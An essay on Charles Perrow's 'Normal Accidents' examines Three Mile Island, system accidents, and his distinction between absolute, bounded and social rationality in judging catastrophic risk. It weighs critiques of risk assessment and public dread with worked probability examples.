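# Charles Perrow on absolute, bounded and social rationality in judging catastrophic risk

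## Perrow's theory of accidents and the dispute over measuring risk

Charles Perrow (1925–2019) was an American sociologist of organisations who taught at Yale University. His best-known book, *Normal Accidents: Living with High-Risk Technologies* (1984), is about why nuclear plants, chemical works, ships and aircraft fail. Most of it consists of accident histories, from which Perrow built a theory that serious accidents in certain kinds of system come from the system's structure, and that better training and more safety devices will not eliminate them.

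The last chapter is about how to decide which technologies to keep if some are bound to have accidents and a few of those accidents could kill thousands of people. Engineers and economists calculated the expected deaths and weighed them against the benefits. Much of the public distrusted their answers, above all on nuclear power. Perrow largely took the public's side, basing his argument on a distinction between three kinds of rationality, which he called absolute, bounded, and social and cultural. A reactor accident had led him to this distinction.

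### Three Mile Island

According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the main pumps that sent water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, stopped working at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979. Without that water, nothing carried heat away from the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but no water got through because maintenance workers had closed the valves on their pipes two days earlier and nobody had reopened them. The reactor shut itself down, but its core went on giving off heat, as cores do for days. The pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, then stuck open when it should have closed. The fourth failure was an indicator light on the control panel that showed only that the valve had received the command to close. All four failures fell within thirteen seconds, according to Dick Piccard's course review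 of *Normal Accidents* (2011). Cooling water then drained through the open valve for 140 minutes, while the operators, relying on readings that were correct but misleading, cut back the emergency injection of water, as they had been trained to do. More than half the core melted. In an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow credits someone who arrived fresh about two hours into the accident with saving the rest. Little radioactivity escaped, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable effect on anyone's health.

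A President's Commission investigated and blamed the operators more than anyone else. Perrow, who had written a paper for the Commission on the organisational side of the accident, disagreed, first in an article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), and then in the book. Each failure was small and manageable by itself, but nobody had foreseen the combination. His strongest evidence concerns the emergency injection of water. After the accident the reactor's builder, Babcock and Wilcox, sent out new instructions that favoured keeping the water running. Several months later the staff of another plant followed them, with dangerous results, and the instructions reverted to something close to the old ones. If the experts could not settle the right action with months to think, it is harder to call what the operators did an error.

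One weakness in Perrow's account is that the Three Mile Island accident looks preventable, because a similar incident had happened eighteen months earlier. In September 1977 the operators of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had met the same stuck valve and had cut back the water in the same way. Their plant was running at about nine per cent of capacity, and they found the fault before it did any damage. An engineer who investigated wrote a memo urging Babcock and Wilcox to warn other plants, but the memo was still circulating within the company when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Perrow replies that warnings stand out only afterwards. Utilities were sending the NRC some 2,000 event reports a year, and operators could hardly have remembered them all and picked out the right one in an emergency. His reply is fair about the reports in general, but less convincing about a memo that described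 the same mistake.

### System accidents, and why they are "normal"

Perrow calls what happened a system accident, which he defines on page 70 of the book as the "unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". He contrasts it with the much more common component failure accident, in which something breaks and the consequences follow a sequence the designers had anticipated. A system becomes prone to system accidents when it has two properties together.

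Interactive complexity means that the parts can affect one another in unplanned and hard-to-see ways, often just because they are next to each other. Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, quotes the case of an airliner over Iowa on which a bundle of wires had chafed where it ran behind a coffee maker. Normally that would have caused a small short circuit and blown a fuse. But one wire touched the coffee maker, a much larger current burned the insulation off the others, and a circuit breaker failed to open. The plane was still heavy when the crew landed it at night, without landing flaps or anti-skid brakes, and it ran off the end of the runway. Shared components and indirect information can also cause unexpected interactions. At Three Mile Island, for example, no instrument measured the water level in the core.

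In a tightly coupled system, failures spread fast, with little slack or time to recover. The steps run in a fixed order and cannot be delayed, there is only one way to do the job, and any substitute or buffer must be designed in. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise. When complexity produces an unexpected failure, tight coupling takes away the time people might have had to understand it.

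Many readers have misunderstood the word "normal", by which Perrow means that such accidents are inherent in the system, however often they happen. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he writes on page 5, and he goes on to call system accidents uncommon, even rare. Three years earlier, in the 1981 article, he had made a stronger claim, calling them "infrequent, but far from rare" and expecting about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear plants within five years. Piccard reports the book's rough numbers, which start from the roughly 3,000 event reports a year then coming from nuclear plants. Perrow guessed that a tenth of them described accidents and the rest incidents, and that perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of the accidents were system accidents. That comes to between 15 and 30 system accidents a year, hardly any of which hurt anybody.

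Perrow came to stress that inevitable accidents do not make catastrophes inevitable. In December 1984, some months after the book appeared, gas from a Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. None caused a disaster like Bhopal, Perrow explains, because a catastrophe also needs the wrong wind or a spark, and people living nearby who get no warning. He adds that Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each. A reviewer in MIT Technology Review (2000) thought that these disasters had borne out his warnings perfectly. Perrow's own reading is more candid and more awkward for him, since it puts the most notorious technological disasters of the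 1980s outside the category his theory was built to explain.

Perrow places systems on a chart with complexity on one axis and coupling on the other. A nuclear plant is high on both. A dam is as tightly coupled as anything on the chart, but its interactions are linear, meaning that they run in a sequence people can follow. When part of a dam gives way, everyone understands what is happening, though they may be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Decisions there have many unexpected effects, but a colleague can take an absent teacher's class and a dean can withdraw a foolish ruling. The post office is linear and loosely coupled, and a late sack of mail does not disrupt other deliveries. A system's position on the chart does not measure how dangerous it is, as the university shows. Perrow uses a separate concept for that, catastrophic potential, which is the capacity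 to kill hundreds of people at once or to harm very many people or later generations.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), four engineering and management scholars, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, question where Perrow placed industries on his chart of complexity and coupling. They object that he gives a whole industry one position, when engineers choose how much complexity and coupling to put into each design. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the system. They also compare the chart with accident rates, pointing out that airliners are in the dangerous corner but seldom crash, while manufacturing is in the safe corner even though refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. The manufacturing example is mistaken, because Perrow placed chemical plants near nuclear plants. Overall accident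 rates are also not quite the right test, since most accidents are component failures, about which the chart makes no prediction. The objection to giving a whole industry one position still holds, and so does a doubt that Perrow himself raised in a footnote, which Leveson and colleagues quote. He may have inferred how complex and tightly coupled a system was partly from how often it had system accidents. To the extent that he did, the chart cannot also explain those accidents.

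### The profession of measuring risk

Piccard reports that, by Perrow's count, reactors as large as the one that melted at Three Mile Island had fewer than 35 reactor-years of operation at the time of the accident. That record was too short to estimate the risk of a meltdown from past events, as insurers do with house fires, so engineers calculated it by working up from the reactor's individual parts.

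By 1982, risk assessment was becoming a profession. An essayist in The New York Review of Books that September dated its official beginning to 1969, when Chauncey Starr published "Social benefits versus technological risk" in the journal *Science*. When the essay appeared, Starr was vice chairman of the Electric Power Research Institute, which the utility companies financed. The field had a Society for Risk Analysis, a journal, and consultants who would assess any kind of risk. The essayist thought it arose from public alarm about cancer and nuclear meltdown, which protest groups had raised from about 1965. Industry and government wanted an answer that put each danger in proportion.

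These people practise quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how likely harmful events are and how much harm they would do, often to compare technologies. For a machine, it starts with a fault tree, a diagram of everything that might go wrong and how failures might combine. The analyst assigns each failure a probability and uses these to calculate the probability of the disaster at the top of the tree. Suppose a reactor has three safety devices, each of which fails once in a hundred demands. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million demands. But if the devices share a power supply that fails once in a thousand demands, they fail together about once in a thousand, which is a thousand times more often than the first estimate. Engineers call this a common-mode failure and look hard for it, but they can include in the tree only the connections they have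 thought of. Adding backups may not help. Perrow, on page 73, cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who argued that the extra components were themselves the main source of such failures.

The other half of the calculation is harm. The analyst multiplies the probability of each possible accident by the number of deaths it would cause and adds up the results:

expected deaths per year = *p*₁*d*₁ + *p*₂*d*₂ + …

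where *p* is the yearly probability of an accident and *d* the deaths in it. The New York Review of Books essay happens to contain a figure that shows how this works. In 1978 a British government report put the chance of an accident killing more than 1,500 people at a liquefied gas site on an island in the Thames at one in a thousand per year. One thousandth of 1,500 is 1.5, so by this measure the danger equals that of an activity which reliably kills three people every two years. The analyst can now set it beside the benefits of the gas, or beside the deaths from coal. Philip Handler, a former president of the National Research Council, had asked in 1979 whether a very small chance of a very large catastrophe is more or less acceptable than the near certainty of a few deaths every year; a reviewer of Perrow's book in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* (1985) quotes the question.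 The formula has an answer built in: if the products are equal, so are the risks.

The most prominent exercise of this kind before Three Mile Island was the reactor safety study that Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer, directed in the 1970s. In his one line on the study, Perrow writes that it relied on probabilistic risk analysis and found core melts and the like to be "virtually impossible". The wording is Perrow's, and a study of this type produces a small probability, never an impossibility. A core then melted at Three Mile Island. A single event cannot refute a small probability, but it gives people who cannot check the fault trees a reason to question them.

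### Bounded rationality and heuristics

The calculation assumes somebody who can list the options, attach a probability and a value to every outcome, and choose the best. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, argued in the mid-twentieth century that real people do not and cannot decide like this. They have limited information, time and mental capacity, so they look through the options until they find one that is good enough. Simon called this bounded rationality. He did not mean that people are stupid, since it is sensible to stop searching when further search would take more effort than it is worth. Perrow had long used the idea in his work on organisations, and *Theorizing about organizations* (2019) singles it out as particularly important to him. In *Accidents, Normal* he adds that risky systems are especially exposed to these limits because they involve so much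 uncertainty.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, two Israeli psychologists, tested such limits in experiments in the 1970s. They found that heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use to judge or decide without full calculation, work well much of the time but fail in systematic ways. One such error is neglect of the base rate, which is how common something is in the population. On pages 318 and 319, Perrow discusses an experiment in which subjects judge how likely something is to be true of a man called Jack. They use the base rate when they are told nothing about him, but when they are given a description that doesn't help with the judgment, they ignore the base rate and rely on the description. Results like this made it easy to think that people who feared reactors were making the same sort of mistake.

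### Three kinds of rationality

Perrow uses "absolute rationality" to mean judging risks by calculating probabilities, deaths, costs and benefits, with every death counted equally. In Piccard's example, fifty people killed on a state's roads over a holiday weekend count the same as fifty killed in one town of a hundred. Perrow disapprovingly describes this form of rationality as "enjoyed primarily by economists and engineers".

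Bounded rationality, which Perrow also calls limited rationality, is reasoning with shortcuts when information, time and mental capacity are limited. He associates it with "a growing wing of risk assessors" who draw on the psychologists' experiments. This grouping is a little uneven, because engineers and economists practise absolute rationality, while these assessors mostly study bounded rationality in other people.

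Social and cultural rationality, or social rationality, is judgement that draws on shared values, social ties and the fact that different people notice different things. Perrow says it "is what most of us live by", and he uses it to defend the public's dread of catastrophe.

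## Absolute rationality, bounded rationality and what calculated risk leaves out

Perrow begins his defence of the public by attacking the calculation of risk. Between pages 304 and 324 he makes several complaints against absolute rationality, which vary in strength. He runs them together, though a reader could accept any one of them and reject the others. In *Beyond Body Counts*, a review of the book, the Harvard public policy specialist Kelman found the discussion of economists' methods "oversimplified if at times insightful". Both parts of that verdict seem fair when the complaints are considered separately.

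### Equal numbers of deaths

One complaint is that absolute rationality counts every death equally. Suppose one technology kills 100 people a year in separate accidents across a country. Another has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing 10,000 people in a single community. Both cause 100 expected deaths a year (0.01 × 10,000 = 100 for the second), so they are equally bad by the standard of absolute rationality.

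Over fifty years, the first technology kills about 5,000 people. The second has about a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of killing nobody and a 40 per cent chance of killing 10,000 or more. Piccard points out that the survivors' situation also differs. A hundred scattered deaths leave a hundred bereaved families in towns that still function, whereas ten thousand deaths in one place may also kill the neighbours, employers and doctors the survivors would have relied on.

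Many people object to giving concentrated deaths any extra weight because they find it irrational, or even morally repugnant, to value a life by how many others end at the same moment. This argument is persuasive about the dead, but it does not account for the survivors, who lose their community as well as the people who died.

An assessor who wants to count that loss can do so. One way is to raise the deaths in each accident to some power *a* greater than 1 before multiplying by the probability:

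weighted harm per year = *p*₁*d*₁ᵃ + *p*₂*d*₂ᵃ + …

With *a* = 1.2, the hundred single deaths still score 100, but the rare catastrophe scores about 631. With *a* = 1.5 it scores 10,000. The gap depends entirely on the exponent, which cannot be derived from accident records. The assessor can also, for example, give double weight to deaths among people who get nothing from the technology. Kunreuther (1982), in *Risk*, a collection of seminar papers, observes that such weights can change which policy ranks first: leaving cigarettes alone favours smokers and the tobacco industry, and banning them does the reverse. Even with both adjustments, the score assumes the 1 per cent is correct and leaves out whether the community agreed to the danger and who had the authority to choose the weights.

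Perrow also counts deaths. On page 343, he treats an accident that kills more than 100 passengers as a catastrophe, and adds that a threshold of 200 would not change his analysis. The reviewer in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* therefore calls "catastrophic potential" a euphemism for a body count. This goes a little too far, because a threshold treats deaths differently from a sum. But the criticism does show that Perrow's real disagreement with the assessors is over how they weight deaths, and they could change those weights and still calculate risk.

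### Past deaths and possible deaths

On page 322 Perrow describes an expert who compares nuclear power with coal by adding up the deaths per megawatt to date, and who judges DNA research by how many experiments have gone on without an accident. Perrow would ask what could happen. The example above shows why he has a point. The two technologies have the same expected deaths, but after twenty years the first has killed 2,000 people, while the second has an 82 per cent chance of having killed no one. A comparison of past deaths will therefore probably favour the second technology strongly.

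This complaint is much stronger against crude comparisons of safety records than against quantitative risk assessment. Engineers drew fault trees for reactors because the safety record was too short. They would naturally reply to Perrow that a bad estimate calls for a better one. The space shuttle supports them, because a better estimate existed and managers did not use it. Piccard recalls that the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around one in 100,000 per flight or lower, while engineers and technicians closer to the equipment put it at one in 100 or 200.

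Sometimes no better estimate is available. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, examines Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet in April 1988. The pilots landed the plane, but the rushing air had swept out a flight attendant, the only person who died. The designers had prepared for a rupture by dividing the metal skin into panels ten inches square, with straps between them to redirect any crack, so that a tear would open a single flap and let the pressure out gently. For extra safety, they allowed for a 40-inch tear across two panels, based on their estimate of the damage a broken engine blade might do. Engineers also believed that fatigue cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them. But salt water had crept between the layers of the skin, corroded them and strained the rivets, and the whole section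 tore away at once.

Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by engineering beliefs that were logical and well founded but false. A system accident, by contrast, does not usually challenge established engineering knowledge. The official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance, though the airline protested that the aircraft met every requirement. But better maintenance would not have made the designers' beliefs about tearing correct, and an assessor who had built a fault tree on those beliefs would have got the wrong answer even with no error in the analysis.

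Downer adds that epistemic accidents are likely to recur until engineers understand them, and that engineers learn from them. The assessors' reply is therefore partly right, since estimates do improve, but some of the improvement comes only after an accident. That was bearable for the 737, but it is a poor way to learn about a technology whose first bad accident could kill 10,000 people. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* similarly argues that engineers can calculate how often single parts fail, but that when the parts of a complex system are closely coupled, the probabilities may rise in ways nobody knows.

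Kelman thought Perrow and the defenders of nuclear power disagreed more about how likely a meltdown was than about how bad it would be. If he is right, much of the argument over equal deaths is unnecessary in the nuclear case. Someone could fully accept absolute rationality and still agree with Perrow about reactors, because they think a meltdown is more likely than the defenders do.

### Imposed and chosen risks, active and passive risks

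Risk assessors already distinguished voluntary risks, such as hang-gliding, from involuntary ones, such as chemicals leaching from a waste dump. Perrow argues on page 309 that this distinction leaves out whether a firm imposes a risk for profit when it could reduce it. He cites Ford's decision not to buffer the Pinto's fuel tank and General Motors' rejection of its engineers' warnings that the Corvair would flip over without a $15 stabilising bar. A driver who accepts the ordinary dangers of the road has not agreed to such decisions.

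Perrow also objects to using smoking as the standard example of a voluntary risk. He points out on page 312 that field rations in the Second World War included five cigarettes per meal, that airlines used to hand out free cigarettes, and that advertising helped addict people. Anyone who compares an addict's risk with textile workers' risk of brown lung disease, and concludes that the workers have little to complain about, overstates how much choice the smoker had.

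He then distinguishes active risks, over which the exposed person has some control, from passive risks, over which that person has none. This distinction is separate from the one between voluntary and involuntary risks, as his examples on pages 312 and 313 show.

| | Active: some control | Passive: no control |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | skiing, parachuting | a holiday flight, a crowded stadium |
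| Involuntary | driving to work | a bursting dam, an exploding plant |

The distinction between active and passive risks matters to Perrow because it suggests who should act. The market offers a rough remedy for active risks, since people can buy a safer car or ski on an easier slope. They have no such choices with passive risks, so the government must step in.

But control can mislead people. Kunreuther reports that fewer than a fifth of Americans in private vehicles wore the seat belts fitted in every car, although motor vehicles killed 47,700 people in 1977. Laboratory studies suggested that one reason was that people thought an accident too improbable to worry about. An assessor could fairly say that drivers tolerate the road because they underestimate its danger. Perrow concedes part of this on page 314, saying that consumers often ignore even well-known risks. He also describes how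 better ski equipment and smoother slopes drew in novices, who had accidents and ran into the experts. The distinction between active and passive risks therefore explains why people object more to some risks than to others and gives a reason for regulating the passive ones, but it does not show that the active ones are small.

### Who gains and who pays

A total of expected deaths does not show who dies. On page 67 Perrow sorts victims into four groups: operators, passengers and other users, bystanders, and fetuses and future generations. From the first group to the last, the number of victims rises, compensation shrinks and people know less about the risk they run. On page 310 he cites the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who observed that cost-benefit analysis is "mute with regard to distribution of wealth in society". In such an analysis, a project that only moved wealth from one group to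 another would have costs but no benefits, because the transfer costs money and leaves total wealth unchanged.

The assessors can reasonably answer that numbers bring trade-offs into the open. Kunreuther gives the case of power mowers, whose moving blades injured about 75,000 Americans a year, nearly 10,000 of whom lost fingers or toes. According to the industry, a proposed safety standard would have added $35 to the price of a mower. Whoever accepts or rejects that standard is putting a price on fingers, and the calculation at least lets other people see the price and dispute it. Shrader-Frechette (1991) notes in *Risk and Rationality* that American safety rules implied spending $30,000 to save a car passenger's life and $5 million to save a steelworker's. Risk assessors themselves complained about the discrepancy, which nobody could have found without working out the figures.

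They can also point out that giving up a technology may lead to more deaths. If a country replaces the second technology in the example with one that kills 150 people every year, it loses 50 more lives a year on average. It may still prefer the steadier loss, but somebody should state how many more people will die. Perrow is weak on this. His definition of a high-risk system leaves out the smoke and greenhouse gases from burning fossil fuels because, as Piccard explains, they do their harm by design and over a wide area. Yet on page 11 he offers "safe coal-fired plants", along with solar energy, as an alternative to nuclear power. Leaving the smoke out of that comparison omits most of what an assessor would count against coal. The Columbia reviewer found his neglect of ordinary pollution "strangely myopic" in an author so worried about future generations.

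Perrow's most political complaint is that risk assessment "all too frequently (but not always) conveniently supports" what elites want to do (p. 314). He notices that people who lament the public's lost appetite for risk mean corporate and military risks. The same people turn cautious about a guaranteed income or a heroin maintenance programme, though these are risky experiments too. The observation is shrewd, but it cannot show that any particular estimate is wrong, because a self-interested person can calculate correctly. Evidence that the assessors' errors usually favoured industry would strengthen his complaint.

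The philosopher Shrader-Frechette makes a version of the complaint that does not depend on anyone's motives. She divides risk assessment into three stages: identifying a hazard, estimating how much harm it could do, and evaluating whether that harm is acceptable. She argues that value judgements enter at every stage, and that different judgements in the first two can lead to radically different policies at the third. By her account, engineers such as Chauncey Starr hold that at least the estimates are value-free. Experts typically contrast the public's "perceived risk" with an "actual risk" that they define as the average yearly probability of death. An assessor who adopts that definition has already chosen to exclude ruined towns and nonfatal injuries from the risk.

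She still thinks some estimates are better than others. She criticises the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky for treating risks as social constructs, and argues that science is objective in several important senses even though it involves value judgements. She thinks assessors should keep calculating risks and openly debate the ethical choices involved with the public. Her approach is more useful than Perrow's suspicion of elites because it shows critics where in an assessment to look.

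### Base rates and context

Perrow is friendlier to the researchers who study bounded rationality. He says on page 315 that Decision Research, the company in Eugene, Oregon, where Fischhoff and his colleagues worked, has done the best work in the field. But he is dismissive of the experiments. He describes the subjects as unmotivated and "largely undergraduates in college psychology courses", and says they take shortcuts through unrealistic problems.

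On page 319 Perrow defends the subjects who ignored the base rate after reading a useless description of Jack. He says they probably thought it would be silly for an experimenter to supply a meaningless description, so they searched it for meaning and found some. People sensibly do the same in conversation. But the "probably" is Perrow's, and he gives no experiment to support it. His defence also explains only why the subjects used the description, not why they ignored the base rate, which they should have used even if they had good reason to trust the description. If 30 people in a group of 100 are engineers, and a description fits engineers twice as often as it fits the rest, someone who uses both facts should put the chance that the person described is an engineer at 46 per cent. Someone who uses the description alone will put it at 67 per cent.

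Perrow knows this. Discussing mine accidents on page 246, he mentions an article in which half of the dead miners had less than a year's experience in their jobs. He declines to conclude that inexperience kills, because nobody had reported what proportion of all miners were inexperienced, which is the question the laboratory subjects failed to ask.

Perrow's argument about context is better. He says that before people estimate anything, they decide what kind of situation they are in, almost effortlessly and without reflection (p. 318). Operators who have concluded that they are dealing with a small pipe break in the secondary system will interpret each instrument reading accordingly. Their later decisions may be perfectly rational and still disastrous, as at Three Mile Island, because they misjudged the situation at the start. Training in probability would not cure this kind of error, because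 it does not come from a failure to calculate.

On page 319, Perrow describes intuitions as an especially unfortunate kind of heuristic, because nobody can inspect them and people cling to them against the evidence. His argument is therefore not a defence of gut feeling. He says that experts earn that title by bringing such hunches into the open and testing them.

### An accident as a signal

Perrow presents the idea he values most in this research on page 320. Experts say that a serious reactor accident will happen perhaps once in 300 years, and then one happens early. The public could treat it as bad luck, the only accident in those 300 years. Or it could be the first of many, and the experts' estimate could be wrong. Since experts have been wrong before, Perrow thinks it is efficient to question them. He adds that the theorist of bounded rationality is not siding with the public about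 nuclear power, "only saying that it is not irrational" to reach the public's conclusion.

Perrow gives no calculation, but probability theory supports him. Suppose that somebody is 90 per cent confident that the experts are right about one accident in 300 years, and gives 10 per cent credence to a rate of one in 20. At least one accident then happens within twenty years. If the experts are right, the chance of that was about 6.5 per cent. If the higher rate is right, it was about 64 per cent, or roughly ten times as much. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, multiplies each starting credence by the chance of what happened:

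(0.10 × 0.64) ÷ (0.10 × 0.64 + 0.90 × 0.065) ≈ 0.52

The credence in the higher rate rises from 10 to 52 per cent. Averaged over both possibilities, the expected frequency rises from one accident in 125 years to about one in 36. Even before anything had gone wrong, a 10 per cent doubt about the experts made the expected frequency more than double their estimate of one in 300.

Twenty years without an accident would have had a much weaker effect, lowering the same person's credence in the higher rate only from 10 to about 4 per cent. So members of the public who react strongly to one accident and hardly at all to years of safe operation are not necessarily inconsistent.

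The result depends heavily on the starting credence, however:

| Credence in one accident per 20 years, before | The same, after at least one accident in 20 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 30% | 81% |
| 50% | 91% |

An engineer who has checked the fault trees might start by putting the chance that the experts are wrong at 1 per cent, while a neighbour puts it at 30 per cent. After the accident, both can reason correctly, yet the engineer may still think the experts are probably right while the neighbour becomes fairly sure they are wrong. Judging whose starting estimate was better also requires knowing how good the engineer's checks were and how often experts in similar positions have been mistaken.

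The signal also applies only to the kind of event that occurred. Three Mile Island was strong evidence against the belief that a melted core was virtually impossible, but much weaker evidence that reactors would kill large numbers of people, because so little radioactivity escaped.

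## Social rationality and the defence of public dread

A serious accident can give the public good reason to doubt the experts' estimates, but Perrow defends more than the public's estimates. He argues that social and cultural rationality captures things that calculation misses (pp. 321–328).

### Experts and the wrong problem

Perrow begins by noting that people are good at different things. He tells an imaginary colleague who counts well that he himself is better at picturing things in three dimensions. Each needs the other because each is limited. These differences give people a lasting reason to stay together. In the usual illustration of cooperation, two people move a rock that neither could move alone, but any partner would do, and the two can part afterwards. Perrow therefore welcomes the limits that psychologists had been listing as defects.

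People with different abilities can disagree about a reactor, and on page 322 Perrow explains why the person who is better with numbers should not automatically win. His working definition of an expert is someone who solves problems faster or better than other people but "runs a higher risk than others of posing the wrong problem", because experts redefine problems to suit their methods. He admits that his own habit of looking for social ties also prejudges the answer.

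*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students saw a fault tree of the reasons a car might not start. Those who saw the whole diagram put 7.8 per cent of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw it without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, so they should have put 46.8 per cent there, but they only doubled the first group's figure. Professional mechanics with about fifteen years' experience did almost as badly, although they knew that ignitions fail. The mechanics and the students both accepted the problem as somebody else had drawn it, so the experiment supports a weaker claim than Perrow's, that experts overlook what a diagram omits about as often as other people do.

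Regulation better illustrates how experts pose different problems. In *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality*, the Harvard policy scholar Jasanoff (2000) compares how three countries handled genetic engineering. American regulators concentrated on the products and decided that the process posed no special hazard. British policymakers still worried about the process, which they thought nobody understood well enough. Germans also saw a social danger, since the technique seemed to give the state power to reshape nature and human identity. They wanted a law covering the whole enterprise. None of them could have settled which of these questions to ask by estimating the harm from a modified crop more precisely.

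### How four groups rated thirty risks

Perrow's evidence about the public comes mainly from surveys by the same three psychologists. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked people to rate the risk of thirty activities and technologies, including handguns, X-rays, power mowers and nuclear power. Each person gave 10 to the least risky item and scored the others in proportion, so 200 meant twenty times as risky. The three lay groups came from Eugene, Oregon, and consisted of members of the League of Women Voters, college students, and business and professional people from the Active Club, a service organisation. The fifteen experts came from around the country and worked in risk assessment. They included a geographer, a lawyer and an economist, so they knew more about risk in general than about any particular hazard.

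| Group | Number of people | Rank of nuclear power (1 = riskiest) | Correlation of risk scores with yearly deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 40 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Students | 30 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Active Club | 25 | 8 | 0.56 |
| Experts | 15 | 20 | 0.92 |

The last column covers the 25 hazards for which the researchers found estimates of yearly deaths. A correlation of 1 would mean that a group's scores rose exactly in step with the deaths. The experts' correlation was close to 1, and Slovic and colleagues concluded that the experts took risk to mean annual deaths. Some of this agreement may be circular, because the researchers had counts of victims for handguns but had to use calculated figures for reactors, which people who work in risk assessment would be inclined to accept.

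The lay groups expected nuclear power to kill few people in an ordinary year. But if the next year were disastrous for nuclear power, almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. Rasmussen's reactor safety study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a year with 100 reactors running. Prompt deaths exclude cancers that appear later, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between the public's estimates and the study's, but the gap is still large.

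All four groups also rated each hazard on nine characteristics: how voluntary, controllable, familiar, dreaded and catastrophic it was, whether a mishap was certain to kill, whether the harm appeared at once, and how well science and the people exposed understood it. The experts and the public gave similar ratings, and both put nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale, but they disagreed about overall riskiness. Ratings of dread and lethality, together with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the League members' and students' risk scores almost perfectly. None of the nine characteristics predicted the experts' scores.

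The agreement was narrower than it looks, because respondents used the dread scale to rate whether people in general could think calmly about a hazard or felt great dread of it. An expert could therefore give reactors a high score without dreading them or thinking that anyone should.

In a later survey of ninety hazards and eighteen characteristics, the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. The group they named dread risk best predicted lay judgements of risk. Perrow lists its characteristics on page 326: lack of control, fatal consequences, high catastrophic potential, dread, an unfair distribution of risks and benefits, and the belief that the risks are growing and hard to reduce. Another group, called unknown risk, covered hazards that are new, delayed in their effects and hard to observe.

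### Thick description

Perrow compares the public's broader judgement to "thick description", a term the anthropologist Clifford Geertz took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records that an eyelid closed, while a thick one records what the wink meant, such as a signal to a friend or mockery of another person's wink, which an observer can know only by understanding the people involved. On page 328 Perrow says that a thin description of a hazard is quantitative, precise and value-free, and suits component failures because they follow a predictable sequence. A thick description includes people's values, social ties and scepticism about human-made systems, and he thinks it suits system accidents, which follow no predictable sequence.

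The comparison is suggestive but loose. Geertz meant an interpretation that a trained observer builds up through fieldwork, whereas a score on a dread scale is a very thin description. The traits of dread risk also don't include complex interactions or tight coupling. Someone may dread a dam burst because it would drown a whole valley, even though dams are linear systems. Unknown risk is closer to what Perrow means by a system accident, but dread predicted lay judgements better. The surveys are therefore good evidence that the public cares about catastrophic potential, but only weak evidence that it has noticed the features Perrow thinks make accidents inevitable.

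### From dread to reasonable dread

Surveys can show that people dread reactors, but Perrow needs a further premise to conclude that the dread is reasonable. He draws on three without separating them. The first is that people dread features the hazard really has, the second is that dread is itself a harm, and the third is that dread expresses values that experts have no authority to overrule.

The case that dread responds to real features of a risk is fairly strong. Medical X-rays carry radiation risks similar to those people fear from reactors, but Slovic and colleagues report that people do not dread X-rays and often underestimate their danger. These reactions are consistent because patients agree to X-rays and benefit from them, and an X-ray cannot kill many people at once.

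How much weight a catastrophe deserves is harder to settle. Starr and Chris Whipple, in Kunreuther's seminar collection, report two opposing arguments. Zeckhauser thought that a disaster harms society less per death than scattered accidents do, because it leaves fewer bereaved survivors for each victim. Wilson pointed out that small accidents killed about two million people a year worldwide, or four billion over 2,000 years, and that births replaced them. He argued that a single accident killing four billion people, roughly everyone then alive, would be unacceptable even once in 2,000 years. Wilson is plainly right about that case, since nobody would be left to recover, but no reactor accident approaches that scale.

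People can also dread a real feature and exaggerate its size. Slovic and colleagues discuss a shortcut called availability, in which people judge an event to be likely because examples come easily to mind. People in their studies thought that homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes, when strokes killed about eleven times as many. Two newspapers on opposite coasts ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost a hundred times as many people. People's judgements of how often various causes led to death closely followed the newspaper coverage, even after the researchers allowed for the true frequencies. The researchers acknowledge that the newspapers may have been following their readers' interests. But reactors get heavy news coverage and are associated with nuclear war, so they are an obvious candidate for the same error.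 Someone who dreads them because of an expected 100,000 deaths relies on a factual belief that could be false.

The claim about values does not depend on such estimates, and it had support within the nuclear establishment. Alvin Weinberg, a former head of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argues in Kunreuther's collection that setting a safety standard is a political act even when scientists can measure the risk. The American speed limit of 55 miles an hour was thought to save several thousand lives a year, and a lower limit would have saved more. The choice of 55 was political, and no calculation could have shown that it was correct.

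Patrick Humphreys, a decision analyst, gives a more revealing example in the same collection. He quotes Anna Gyorgy, an anti-nuclear campaigner who feared that guarding plutonium for thousands of years would require an authoritarian state. Humphreys concludes that she mainly feared losing control over how she lived, a concern that no estimate of radiation deaths could address. He adds that when public inquiries accept evidence only about physical risks, the two sides typically stay as far apart as before.

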